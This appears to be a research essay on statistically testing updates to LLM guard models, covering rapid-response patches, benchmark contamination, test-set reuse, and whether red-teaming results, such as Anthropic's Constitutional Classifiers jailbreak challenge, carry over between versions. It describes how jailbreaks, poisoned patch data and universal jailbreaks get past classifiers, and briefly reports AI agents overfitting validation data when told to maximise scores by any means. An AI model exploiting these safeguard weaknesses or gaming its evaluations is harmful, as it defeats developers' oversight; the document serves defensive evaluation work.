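In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested patches to the guard model Llama Guard 2. They used six attack strategies and assumed that the developer had seen only a few successful examples of each. A language model imitated these examples to write about 1,000 new attacks per strategy, with different harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on these attacks and on harmless queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, then set its threshold to keep the refusal rate at its original level.

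Peng and colleagues tested the patched model on new attacks using the same strategies, altered versions of those strategies that it had not been trained on, and harmless WildChat queries. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that drew a harmful answer from the protected model, and averaged it over three protected models. With one example per strategy, the patch cut this rate by 99.6% for the original strategies and 93.6% for the altered ones. Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly.

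The altered attacks helped separate good patches from brittle ones. Text-matching rules written by a language model also cut the success of the original strategies more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered ones. Without the imitation attacks, fine-tuning left an average attack success rate of 12% across the original and altered strategies, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

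Peng and colleagues call the altered attacks out-of-distribution, but each one modifies a strategy the guard model had trained on, so the results do not show how the model handles a new strategy. Later work suggests it might do badly, since a detector that Piet and colleagues retrained weekly missed some attacks of kinds absent from its training data.

The test on harmless queries is also narrow. The training and test queries both came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the low refusal rate may partly reflect adaptation to that source. Ordinary chatbot queries seldom look like attacks, so the test could have missed a loss like the one in Akhi's last row. *Rapid Poison* (2026) adds that attackers who corrupt the examples behind a patch can cause severe failures in the guard model in one subject area, which is a reason to test harmless inputs from many fields.

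### Public benchmarks and fresh prompts

Public benchmarks can end up in a guard model's training data without the developer choosing to include them. *Gate AI* argues that the common prompt-injection datasets are almost certainly in the pretraining data of any detector built on a modern language model. Developers can check their own fine-tuning data, though not always completely. HiveTraceGuard-Pro caught 99.9% of attacks in a Russian test set, at least 27.1% of which overlapped with its training data. The overlap check compared texts only within one language, so it would miss test prompts whose translations were in the training data.

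Young's comparison of public and newly written prompts shows the largest gaps for guard models, but the sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard model that lets almost everything through will therefore score much better on the public set. Young's totals allow a rough estimate of recall alone, with ranges that depend on how each model classified the 10 harmless new prompts.

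| | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard's 26-point fall in accuracy almost disappears, because the model missed most attacks in both sets. Qwen3Guard's fall remains between 53 and 62 points. Separating the effect of leaked test prompts from that of harder wording, such as harmful requests disguised as business or research, would require new prompts written in the same style as the public ones.

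A contaminated benchmark can still reveal a regression. If both versions were trained on the same benchmark prompts, a drop in the new version's score is a warning, but a rise is weaker evidence of improvement, particularly if the update added data from the same source.

### Keeping some tests unfamiliar

A regression suite can include a whole attack family, language or harm category that was withheld from training. Withholding a random sample is not enough, because prompts from one source often share a style that a classifier can learn instead of learning to detect harm. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. The AUROC was 0.996 on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 when each dataset was withheld in turn. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time.

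Mo and colleagues found a larger drop in guard models when they withheld two data sources from fine-tuning. A fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 91.3 on familiar sources and 36.9 on the withheld ones, although its accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 81.5%. Part of the drop in F1 comes from the mix of inputs, since the scores imply that at least three-quarters of the withheld inputs were harmless, while most of the familiar ones were harmful. But the mix can't explain the whole drop, because Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned on the same data, had an F1 of 66.1 on the withheld sources.

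Guard models sometimes perform well on withheld attack families. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector of attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. Its developers withheld each of four attack families in turn, and the detector caught 99.98% of the withheld attacks on average, with no false positives. All four families pursue the same goal, which may have made the withheld one easy to recognise. Developers should check how much the withheld family differs from the rest before relying on such a result.

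Withholding an attack family from training makes the released model less safe. Akhi's classifier missed more than 80% of obfuscated attacks when its training data contained none, and few companies would accept that miss rate in a deployed product. The developer can instead train two copies, one without the family for testing and one with all the data for release. This takes an extra training run for each withheld family, and the result describes the training method, not the exact model that customers use.

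Sealed sets avoid this problem because the developer withholds only particular test inputs, not a whole kind of attack. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers set aside 156 Russian conversations before starting work and scored them once, after the model was final. The model flagged 40 of the 71 harmless replies, a false positive rate of 56.3%. Its rates on two sets that had guided development were 4.3% and 19.3%. With so few replies, the true rate could be from 45% to 67%, but even 45% is more than twice the higher development result. The replies continued role-play from attack attempts, so their unfamiliar style probably explains more of the difference than overuse of the development sets.

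A sealed set loses its value once the developer changes the model in response to the result, and repeated scoring alone gradually makes results too optimistic. Developers can prepare several sets, open one for each major release and then move it into the ordinary suite. Each replacement requires writing and labelling new examples. Scores on different sets are not directly comparable, so the developer should also run the old version of the model on each newly opened set.

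Fresh tests can also come from inputs that first appeared after the training cut-off. Piet and colleagues' dated attacks made it possible to measure how a fixed detector declined over nine months. But the developer has to wait for new inputs, then find and label the attacks among mostly harmless traffic. Many of those attacks will be copies of older ones. A fair comparison of two versions also requires inputs newer than both versions' training data. With weekly retraining, that leaves only a few days of traffic before the next update.

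## How many test examples are needed, and how often can they be reused?

Fresh test inputs are scarce, so developers need to know how much they can conclude from a small set and how often they can reuse it.

### When a test finds no misses

Suppose a guard model misses a share p of all attacks of some type. The chance that it catches n randomly chosen attacks in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of p at which such a perfect score would occur only 5% of the time:

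(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a guard model catches all 20 attacks in a test, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. A model that misses about one attack in seven would still get a perfect score in one such test out of twenty. If the model catches all 300 attacks in a larger test, the limit is 1.0%. When the number of attacks, n, is large, the limit is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.

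| Attacks tested | Upper limit with no misses | Upper limit with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

To show that the miss rate is below 1%, a developer needs 299 attacks with no misses or 473 with one. Hossain and colleagues' refusal test had 20 prompts, so even a perfect score could not have ruled out a substantial failure rate. The same formula applies to false positives. If a guard model flags none of 300 harmless prompts, its false positive rate could still be 1%.

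The formula assumes that the test inputs are independent. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, mention a competition whose 4,000 or so test examples were brain recordings from only seven people. A guard model's test set has the same weakness if its 300 prompts are 15 rewrites each of 20 requests. Statisticians estimate the effective number of tests as

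N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where N is the number of prompts, m is the number of rewrites per request, and r is the correlation between the results for two rewrites of the same request. If r is 0.5, the 300 prompts are worth about 38 independent ones, and a perfect score limits the miss rate only to about 8%. The limit also covers only the type of attack from which the developer drew the sample.

### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

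Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer runs two versions of a guard model on 2,000 harmful prompts.

| | New version flags | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 1,660 | 40 | 1,700 |
| Old version misses | 20 | 280 | 300 |
| Total | 1,680 | 320 | 2,000 |

Recall falls from 85% to 84%. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this fall, using only the 60 prompts on which the versions disagree. If the versions were equally good, each changed verdict would be as likely to be a positive flip as a negative one, like a coin toss. In 60 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 has a probability of 1.3%. With b negative flips and c positive flips, a quick approximation is

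z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 20 / √60 = 2.58

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the versions were really equal, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.

Now suppose the developer treats the two recall figures as if they came from separate samples. The standard error of the difference is then

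√(0.85 × 0.15 / 2,000 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 2,000) = 1.14 percentage points

The one-point fall is smaller than its standard error, and the p-value is 0.38. The developer would need about 17,500 separate prompts for each version to get evidence as strong as the paired test's.

Pairing, or testing both versions on the same prompts, removes the variation that comes from some prompts being harder than others. It helps most when the versions make similar errors. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) compared 66 image classifiers in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been unrelated. The two guard models in the example agree on 97% of prompts, as expected after a small patch.

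A statistically significant loss may be too small to matter, and a real loss may not reach significance. If only five verdicts change, the two-sided p-value is 0.06 even when all five are negative flips. It is better to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and compare it with the confidence interval. In the example, the 95% interval for the fall in recall runs from 0.2 to 1.8 points, so the update would meet a two-point limit but not a one-point limit.

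### The cost of a guaranteed result

Software teams practise continuous integration, which means running a fixed set of tests on every change to the code. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, adapted this to general classifiers, whose test results depend partly on which examples happen to be in the sample. The user of their system, ease.ml/ci, writes a condition in terms of the new version's accuracy (n), the old version's accuracy (o) and the share of verdicts that differ between them (d). For example,

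n − o > 0.02 ± 0.01

requires a gain of two percentage points, measured to within one point. A measured gain above three points passes and one below one point fails. The user decides in advance whether a result in between counts as a pass or a failure. For a guard model that must not get worse, the safer choice is to count it as a failure.

The user also sets the reliability, such as 99.99%, and the system calculates how many labelled examples the test needs. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average over a random sample differs from the true average by more than a given amount. For a single accuracy figure, the required number of examples is

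N = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. For a one-point error at 99.99% reliability, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.0001, so N is 9.21 / 0.0002, or about 46,000.

A test set used for 32 versions must be larger than one used for a single version. The table gives the number of examples needed for 99.99% reliability across all 32.

| Use of the test set | One-point error | Five-point error |
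|---|---|---|
| One version | 46,052 | 1,843 |
| 32 versions, results withheld from the developers | 63,381 | 2,536 |
| 32 versions, pass or fail released each time | 156,956 | 6,279 |

Recall is measured only on harmful examples, so measuring a guard model's recall this precisely would require 46,000 harmful inputs. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a developer would have to search through about 4.6 million inputs to find them. Few developers could do that for each attack type.

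Hoeffding's inequality requires so many examples because it holds for any true accuracy, including 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample. Far fewer examples are enough when failures are rare. By the formula for perfect scores, a guard model that catches all of 917 attacks has a miss rate below 1% at the same 99.99% reliability.

### Why released results use up a test set

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model that the developers chose without any information about the test examples. If they see no results until all 32 versions are built, they only need to replace δ, the permitted chance of error, with δ/32 for each version. Once they see a result, it can influence the next version, which then depends on the test examples.

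After the first result, the developers might train one version if the model passed and a different one if it failed. There are therefore two possible second versions, four possible third versions and so on. Over 32 rounds, the total is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^31 = 2^32 − 1

or about 4.3 billion possible versions, although the developers will build only 32 of them. Nobody knows in advance which 32, so the test set has to give an accurate result for all 4.3 billion. The chance of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the individual chances, a rule called the union bound. Renggli and colleagues therefore replace δ with δ/2^H, where H is the number of versions.

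The required number of test examples, N, grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible versions, 2^H. Each released result doubles that number but adds only ln 2 / (2ε²) examples to N, or about 3,500 at an error of one percentage point. Using a new test set for each of the 32 versions would take about two million examples in total.

A test set can be reused fewer times if each test reports more than a pass or a fail. A score on 2,000 prompts has 2,001 possible values, so by the same reasoning it can reveal as much as 11 pass-or-fail results. A list of the missed prompts reveals even more.

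One way to reduce the number of test examples needed is to replace the test set as soon as a version passes. While a set is in use, every earlier version tested on it must have failed, so only one history of results is possible, and 63,381 examples are enough for up to 32 versions. This suits pass conditions that are hard to meet, such as a ten-point gain.

Guard model updates pass more often than they fail, so it makes more sense to replace the test set after a fixed number of failures. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that far fewer histories of passes and failures are possible when one of the two outcomes is rare. If the developers retire the set at the third failure, only 5,488 model versions are possible over 32 rounds, instead of 4.3 billion. Hoeffding's formula then requires about 89,000 examples.

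Developers can also reduce labelling by labelling only the inputs on which the two versions disagree. Accuracy can't have changed by more than the share of these inputs. If the versions differ on at most 10% of inputs, Renggli and colleagues need 2,188 labels per release to measure the change in accuracy to within one percentage point at 99.99% reliability. That figure doesn't allow for reusing test examples. For 32 released results, the same formula gives about 6,800 labels per release.

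Renggli and colleagues tried their system on eight successive emotion classifiers from a competition. Hoeffding's inequality alone would have required 44,268 test examples for an error of two percentage points. Because successive versions differed on at most 10% of inputs, the 5,509 available examples were enough. The system kept the seventh version and rejected the eighth. That choice agreed with the versions' test accuracy but not with the developers' own scores.

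### How much overfitting occurs in practice

These sample sizes protect against the worst case, a developer who is actively trying to fit the hidden test set, as Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps*.

Serious overfitting can also happen by accident. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst working with 10,000 random features and random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept features that seemed to predict the label in both the training and test data, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the 10,000 test examples but about 50% on fresh data.

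As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues proposed a program that stands between the analyst and the test set. If the training and test scores are close, the program returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. Otherwise, it returns the test score with random noise added. After doing this a set number of times, it stops answering. In the simulation, this prevented the overfitting.

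*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for competition leaderboards: publish a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 real entries to a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. The leading entries did slightly better on the hidden test data than on the data behind the public leaderboard, the opposite of what overfitting would cause.

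Roelofs and colleagues found the same in a much larger sample of 120 Kaggle competitions, some with tens of thousands of entries. Even among the best entries, any overfitting usually lowered accuracy by less than one point. Most exceptions had either a very small test set (one had 90 examples) or a public test set that was not a random sample. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

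Similarity between models is one reason for the small effect. Mania and colleagues proved that a test set can be reused more times when the models tested on it make similar errors, which should help when testing a series of small patches to one guard model. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) describes another protection, but a guard model with only two labels does not benefit from it.

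Overfitting can still distort a comparison between versions. Suppose 20 candidate patches all have a true recall of 80%, and a developer tests them on 400 harmful prompts. If their results vary independently, the best will score about 83.7% on average, by luck. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured this effect in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* by training 36,000 image and text classifiers. Picking the best of 30 training settings on the test set raised scores by 0.1 to 2.8 points, usually less than the normal variation between runs.

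When Fregonara and colleagues chose the settings for every model this way, only 2 of 40 models overtook a competitor. When they gave just one model the advantage, 18 of 40 did. A guard model developer makes the same unfair comparison by choosing the best of many patches on the regression suite and then using that suite to compare it with an old version that wasn't chosen using the suite. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how to avoid this by repeatedly dividing the examples into one part for choosing the system and another for scoring it.

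Access to the test data carries a much greater risk of overfitting than access to scores. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents develop models for eight tasks. Agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores. When the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 recorded models scored over 10% better on that data than on hidden data. If an AI agent writes guard model patches, the developer should therefore prevent it from accessing the test prompts.

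The Kaggle results are only partly reassuring for guard models. Entrants received scores, but guard model developers often read the missed prompts and train on similar ones. The final test data also usually resembled the public test data, so the results provide no evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

Many real test sets are also far smaller than 10,000 examples. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent whose developers had run a benchmark of about 520 questions 574 times. If every run had led to a pass-or-fail decision that influenced the next version, the worst-case formula would require about two million questions for a one-point error at 99.99% reliability. The paper also found that 200 well-chosen questions predicted the full benchmark score to within about one point on average. Such a subset saves computing time but cannot correct any overfitting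 to the full set.

### Testing many slices at once

Suppose a developer tests 50 slices for a loss, each at the 5% level, after an update that has not changed true performance on any of them. On average, 2.5 slices (50 × 0.05) will fail by chance, which adds up to about 130 false alarms a year with weekly updates. If the slices are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm per update is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. These false alarms arise when two versions are equally good but make different errors, as can happen when they are trained with different random seeds. Rerunning the same model on the same prompts causes none, because no verdicts change.

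Three standard corrections reduce the false alarms:

- **Bonferroni** divides the 5% by the number of slices, so each slice fails only if its p-value is below 0.001. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5% or less.
- **Holm** compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and sometimes finds more losses.
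- **Benjamini–Hochberg** ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.001. That slice and all those ranked before it fail. On average, no more than 5% of failures are false alarms, provided that the slices are independent or tend to rise and fall together.

The table applies them to five invented p-values. The other 45 are all above 0.05.

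| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | 0.00100 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 0.00102 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.0028 | 0.0010 | 0.00104 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.0038 | 0.0010 | 0.00106 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.0200 | 0.0010 | 0.00109 | 0.005 |

Without correction, five slices fail. Four still fail under Benjamini–Hochberg, but only one does under Bonferroni or Holm. Bonferroni can be strict. When Blum and Hardt used it to compare the top competition entry with each of the next nine, only two of the nine differences were significant.

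Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real losses harder to detect. Suppose an update breaks 8% of verdicts on a slice of 100 harmful prompts and fixes none. In a one-sided test for losses, five negative flips and no positive ones are enough at the 5% level, because if both kinds of flip were equally likely, all five would be negative with a probability of 1/32. With a Bonferroni correction, the test needs ten negative flips. The chance of detecting the eight-point loss then drops from 91% to 28%, and restoring it to 91% would take nearly twice as many prompts.

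The developer can divide the 5% unequally, so that the most dangerous kinds of harm get more sensitive tests. If five critical slices get 0.5% each and the other 45 share the rest equally, the chance of detecting the same loss rises from 28% to 55% in a critical slice and falls to 18% in each of the others.

If fresh prompts are available, a better option is to test all 50 slices at the 5% level and then retest only the ones that fail, using new prompts because the original ones would produce the same flips again. An update with no real losses will fail both tests on an average of 0.125 slices, or about one slice in every eight updates. The chance of detecting the eight-point loss in both tests is 0.91 × 0.91, or 83%.

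## Can out-of-distribution evidence from an old version be carried over to a new one?

Fresh test prompts are hardest to get for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, where one round of red-teaming can take more than a thousand hours. Developers would therefore like to keep relying on an old version's results after an update. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The old version passed a costly OOD test.
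2. The new version is close to the old one by some measure.
3. Versions that are close by that measure perform about equally well on the inputs in the test.

The developer already has the old version's test result and can measure how close the two versions are, but usually lacks evidence for the link between closeness and performance. That link is strong for some measures of closeness and weak for others.

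### The disagreement bound

The most reliable measure is the share of inputs on which the two versions give different verdicts. Let a be the share of inputs that change from wrong to right (positive flips) and b the share that change from right to wrong (negative flips). All other inputs leave accuracy as it was, so

change in accuracy = a − b

With only two labels, every changed verdict is a flip, so the share of disagreements is d = a + b. Because neither a nor b can be negative,

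−d ≤ change in accuracy ≤ d

Measuring d requires no labels, so ease.ml/ci uses the same bound to reduce labelling. The bound also holds for guard models that name a harm category. An update to one of these models can replace one wrong category with another, which raises d but not a or b.

Suppose two versions disagree on 300 of 20,000 unlabelled inputs, or 1.5%. Accuracy on the full set can't have changed by more than 1.5 percentage points, and labelling the 300 gives the exact change. If 180 became right and 120 became wrong, accuracy rose by 60 / 20,000, or 0.3 points.

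The inputs must be of the kind that the old test covered. Close agreement on 20,000 English messages says little about messages in Swahili.

### Why recall needs its own bound

Suppose 1% of the 20,000 inputs, or 200, are harmful and the old version flagged 180 of them. The 300 disagreements could include all 180, in which case recall would fall from 90% to zero. If the other 120 disagreements were corrected false alarms, accuracy would fall by only 0.3 percentage points.

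Recall can change by as much as d / h, where d is the share of inputs on which the two versions disagree and h is the share that are harmful. Here that is 1.5% / 1%, or 150%, which is no help because recall can't change by more than 100 percentage points. A guarantee that recall changed by no more than two points would require the versions to disagree on at most 4 of the 20,000 inputs.

To limit how much recall could have changed, the developer has to measure disagreement between the old and new versions on harmful inputs alone. If they disagree on 30 of 2,000 harmful inputs in an unfamiliar format, recall on that sample has changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The developer can also see whether each change is an improvement, since the right answer is always "unsafe". Disagreement on harmless inputs limits the change in the false positive rate in the same way.

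A developer without such a collection can still label the 300 disagreements in ordinary traffic. If none of them is a newly missed harmful input, the formula for perfect scores limits such misses to about 3 / 20,000, or 0.015% of traffic. If 1% of traffic is harmful, that is about 1.5% of harmful inputs. The limit doesn't cover attacks that are absent from the traffic.

### In-distribution accuracy as a proxy

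Research on image classifiers gives some support to a developer who has no unfamiliar inputs to test on and assumes that a new version that does as well as the old one on familiar inputs will also do as well on unfamiliar ones. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on familiar and unfamiliar images. For many pairs of image sets, the results fell almost exactly on a straight line after a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For satellite images from later years, the line accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy on the unfamiliar images.

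The pattern did not hold for tissue samples from a hospital not in the training data. The task has two answers, tumour or no tumour, much like a guard model's. Among models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. If an updated model had kept its 95% accuracy on familiar samples, its developer would have learned almost nothing from that about its accuracy at the new hospital.

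Miller and colleagues' models stayed on the line after changes such as longer training, a different model size or more data of the same kind, but pretraining on other data sometimes put models on a different line. A guard model patch usually adds a new kind of data, so it could also move the model to a different line. Jin and colleagues' language models, for example, kept improving on familiar problems during fine-tuning while they got worse on unfamiliar ones.

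*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can even reverse the relation, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse on OOD inputs. Guard model data could easily have both problems, because people disagree about what is harmful and attacks from one source often share irrelevant wording.

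The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy sometimes exists only because researchers pooled many kinds of unfamiliar input. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies meaningful subsets in which it disappears. An MIT EECS article on this work, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. Their high average score at the second hospital hid the failure.

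Detectors of malicious prompts vary just as much. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes on 29 datasets, withholding each dataset from training in turn. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points across the withheld datasets, compared with about one point when training and test prompts came from the same datasets.

A small design change can also help on one unfamiliar dataset and hurt on another. Fomin compared probes that read the protected model's activations at the end of the user's message with probes that read them a few tokens later. Reading later raised accuracy on one withheld dataset from 43% to 65% and lowered it on another from 71% to 29%. Averaging the two results would have hidden most of both changes.

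### Agreement between several models

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to check for such a line without OOD labels. They measured how often pairs of independently trained image classifiers gave the same answer on familiar and unfamiliar images. When accuracy on the two kinds of images followed a line, agreement followed nearly the same line. The table shows how well a line fitted accuracy and agreement, where 1 is a perfect fit.

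| Unfamiliar images | Fit for accuracy (R²) | Fit for agreement (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| New photos collected in the same way as the originals | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife photos from new camera locations | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Tissue samples from a new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 |

To estimate OOD accuracy, a developer fits a line to the agreement figures and applies it to the known in-distribution accuracy. For the new photos in the first row, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205 on the probit scale. An in-distribution accuracy of 95% is 1.645 on that scale, and

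0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205

which converts back to an OOD accuracy of 88.6%. The line through the true accuracies gives 87.9%. On datasets where agreement followed a line, the method's average error was at most two points. Where it doesn't follow a line, the developer at least has a warning that in-distribution accuracy is a poor guide.

The method is harder to use on successive patches of one guard model, because models that share most of their weights also tend to share their mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested models lightly fine-tuned from a single base model. Only starting the final layer from different random values reliably produced matching lines; changing the order or selection of the training data did not. Many guard models answer in words and keep the base model's final layer, so a developer would probably have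 to train extra models just for this estimate.

Agreement can also rank models well without giving a reliable score for any of them. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting OOD performance, found that rankings by agreement correlated with rankings by true accuracy at 0.926 and 0.979 on two sets of unfamiliar images. A good ranking helps a developer choose between candidate patches, but it doesn't show that the chosen patch still meets a recall target.

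### Similarity of internal representations

Developers can also compare the two versions' activations on the same inputs, for example with CKA, which Hossain and colleagues applied to Granite Guardian. This needs no labels and seems to test the model more deeply than comparing verdicts does, but CKA mostly reflects the directions in which activations vary most. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA failed to detect changes outside the ten directions with the most variation. If a guard model represents a rare kind of harm in a direction with less variation, an update could erase that information while CKA stayed high.

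The same paper tested whether similarity between models predicts similar OOD performance. It sometimes did, but on the hardest set of models no measure did better than chance. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) used the same set, BERT language models trained with different random seeds, and found rank correlations of only 0.08 to 0.23 between CKA and differences in OOD accuracy. A new variant of CKA did best, but its correlations reached only 0.41.

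A very low CKA is still a useful warning, as it was for Granite Guardian, but a high CKA is not good evidence that OOD results carry over.

### Why a red-teaming result is different

Accuracy and recall are averages over a set of inputs, so a few changed verdicts hardly affect them. A red-teaming result records how many ways past the system a certain group of people found while attacking it for a certain time, and a single changed verdict can be enough to give attackers another.

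Suppose the new version misses one in 10,000 of the attack attempts that the old version blocked. A developer who reruns 1,000 of those attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no change. Attackers who make 50,000 random attempts have a 99% chance of finding at least one that now works. Real attackers can do better than random because they learn from each response, and they can reuse whatever they find.

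Close agreement between two versions on ordinary inputs can be badly misleading about how they compare on other inputs, as happened when Angioni and colleagues tested a flip penalty on image classifiers. The table shows the worst of their ten updates, first with the new model unchanged and then after extra training with the penalty.

| | New model installed as it was | New model with extra training |
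|---|---|---|
| Errors on unaltered images | 12.89% | 5.35% |
| Negative flips on unaltered images | 3.27% | 1.12% |
| Errors under attack | 40.65% | 84.05% |
| Images that lost their resistance to attack | 5.25% | 40.35% |

The extra training made the update look safer on every ordinary measure, and it roughly doubled the errors under attack.

A red-teaming result carries over when an update can only add blocks. If a developer lowers the threshold or adds a blocklist, and changes nothing else, the new version still blocks everything the old one blocked, so any attack that would have failed before still fails. The old false positive rate no longer applies, though, because the new version may block more harmless inputs. Raising the threshold can't add false positives, but it may let through attacks that the old version blocked. New weights can change verdicts in both directions, so neither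 the red-teaming result nor the false positive rate carries over.

### A carry-over that people later tested

Anthropic's guard models, called Constitutional Classifiers, are the best-documented case of red-teaming across versions. The company trained them on synthetic examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden content (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

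The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy for getting detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. The ten questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

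Sharma and colleagues then trained classifiers from a smaller model, with a longer list of harmless content and new thresholds. These raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, they helped block more than 95% of synthetic attacks, compared with 14% for the protected model alone. Another version of the improved system did better than the prototype on recorded red-teaming prompts. The researchers cautioned that this result might not be representative, because "red teamers did not specifically target this system".

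In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demo to the public for a week. Its post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak it. The system withstood their attempts for five days. By the end of the seventh day, four participants had gotten it to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The demo and the earlier red-teaming are not exactly comparable, because the demo's questions were all about chemical weapons and an automatic grader gave participants quicker feedback than a real attacker would get. Even so, the two systems' similar robustness in synthetic tests was not enough to show that the prototype's red-teaming result would hold for the improved system.

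### What Anthropic repeated and what it inferred

Three months later, Anthropic had to decide whether another set of classifiers protected a new model, Claude Opus 4, well enough against misuse for weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) combines tests of the new classifiers with results from older classifiers.

| Evidence | System tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
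| Invited red-teaming | Prototype | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| Public challenge | Earlier chemical-weapons classifiers | Four of 339 people answered all eight questions, after at least 33 hours each |
| Attacks recorded in earlier red-teaming | Previous classifiers and release candidates | 93.1% and 98.3% blocked |
| About 10,000 known attacks on 25 biology questions | Release candidates | 99.7% blocked |
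| New red-teaming before release | New classifiers | Several jailbreaks, most of which gave degraded answers |

The large human efforts in the first two rows therefore tested classifiers that Anthropic did not deploy with Opus 4. The company acknowledges this and says the new classifiers might be weaker because they were smaller and Anthropic had set a lower target for false positives. Both differences make missed attacks more likely. In addition, the public challenge concerned chemical weapons, while the classifiers for Opus 4 initially covered only biological ones.

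The main link between the old and new systems is the set of recorded attacks. The share that got through fell from 6.9% to 1.7%, which is good evidence that the new classifiers stopped more of those attacks. But red-teamers had developed the attacks against an early version. The larger automated test is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because its 10,000 prompts cover only 25 questions, an average of 400 variations each.

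The new red-teaming is stronger evidence, because people were attacking the new classifiers directly. Anthropic says it found effective remedies for everything they discovered, but it doesn't report how many people took part or how long they spent. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that the bug bounty, which pays people for finding jailbreaks, tested the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7 before launch and moved to Opus 4 only at launch. A different protected model may respond differently to the same attack, so applying the pre-launch bounty results to Opus 4 also required some extrapolation.

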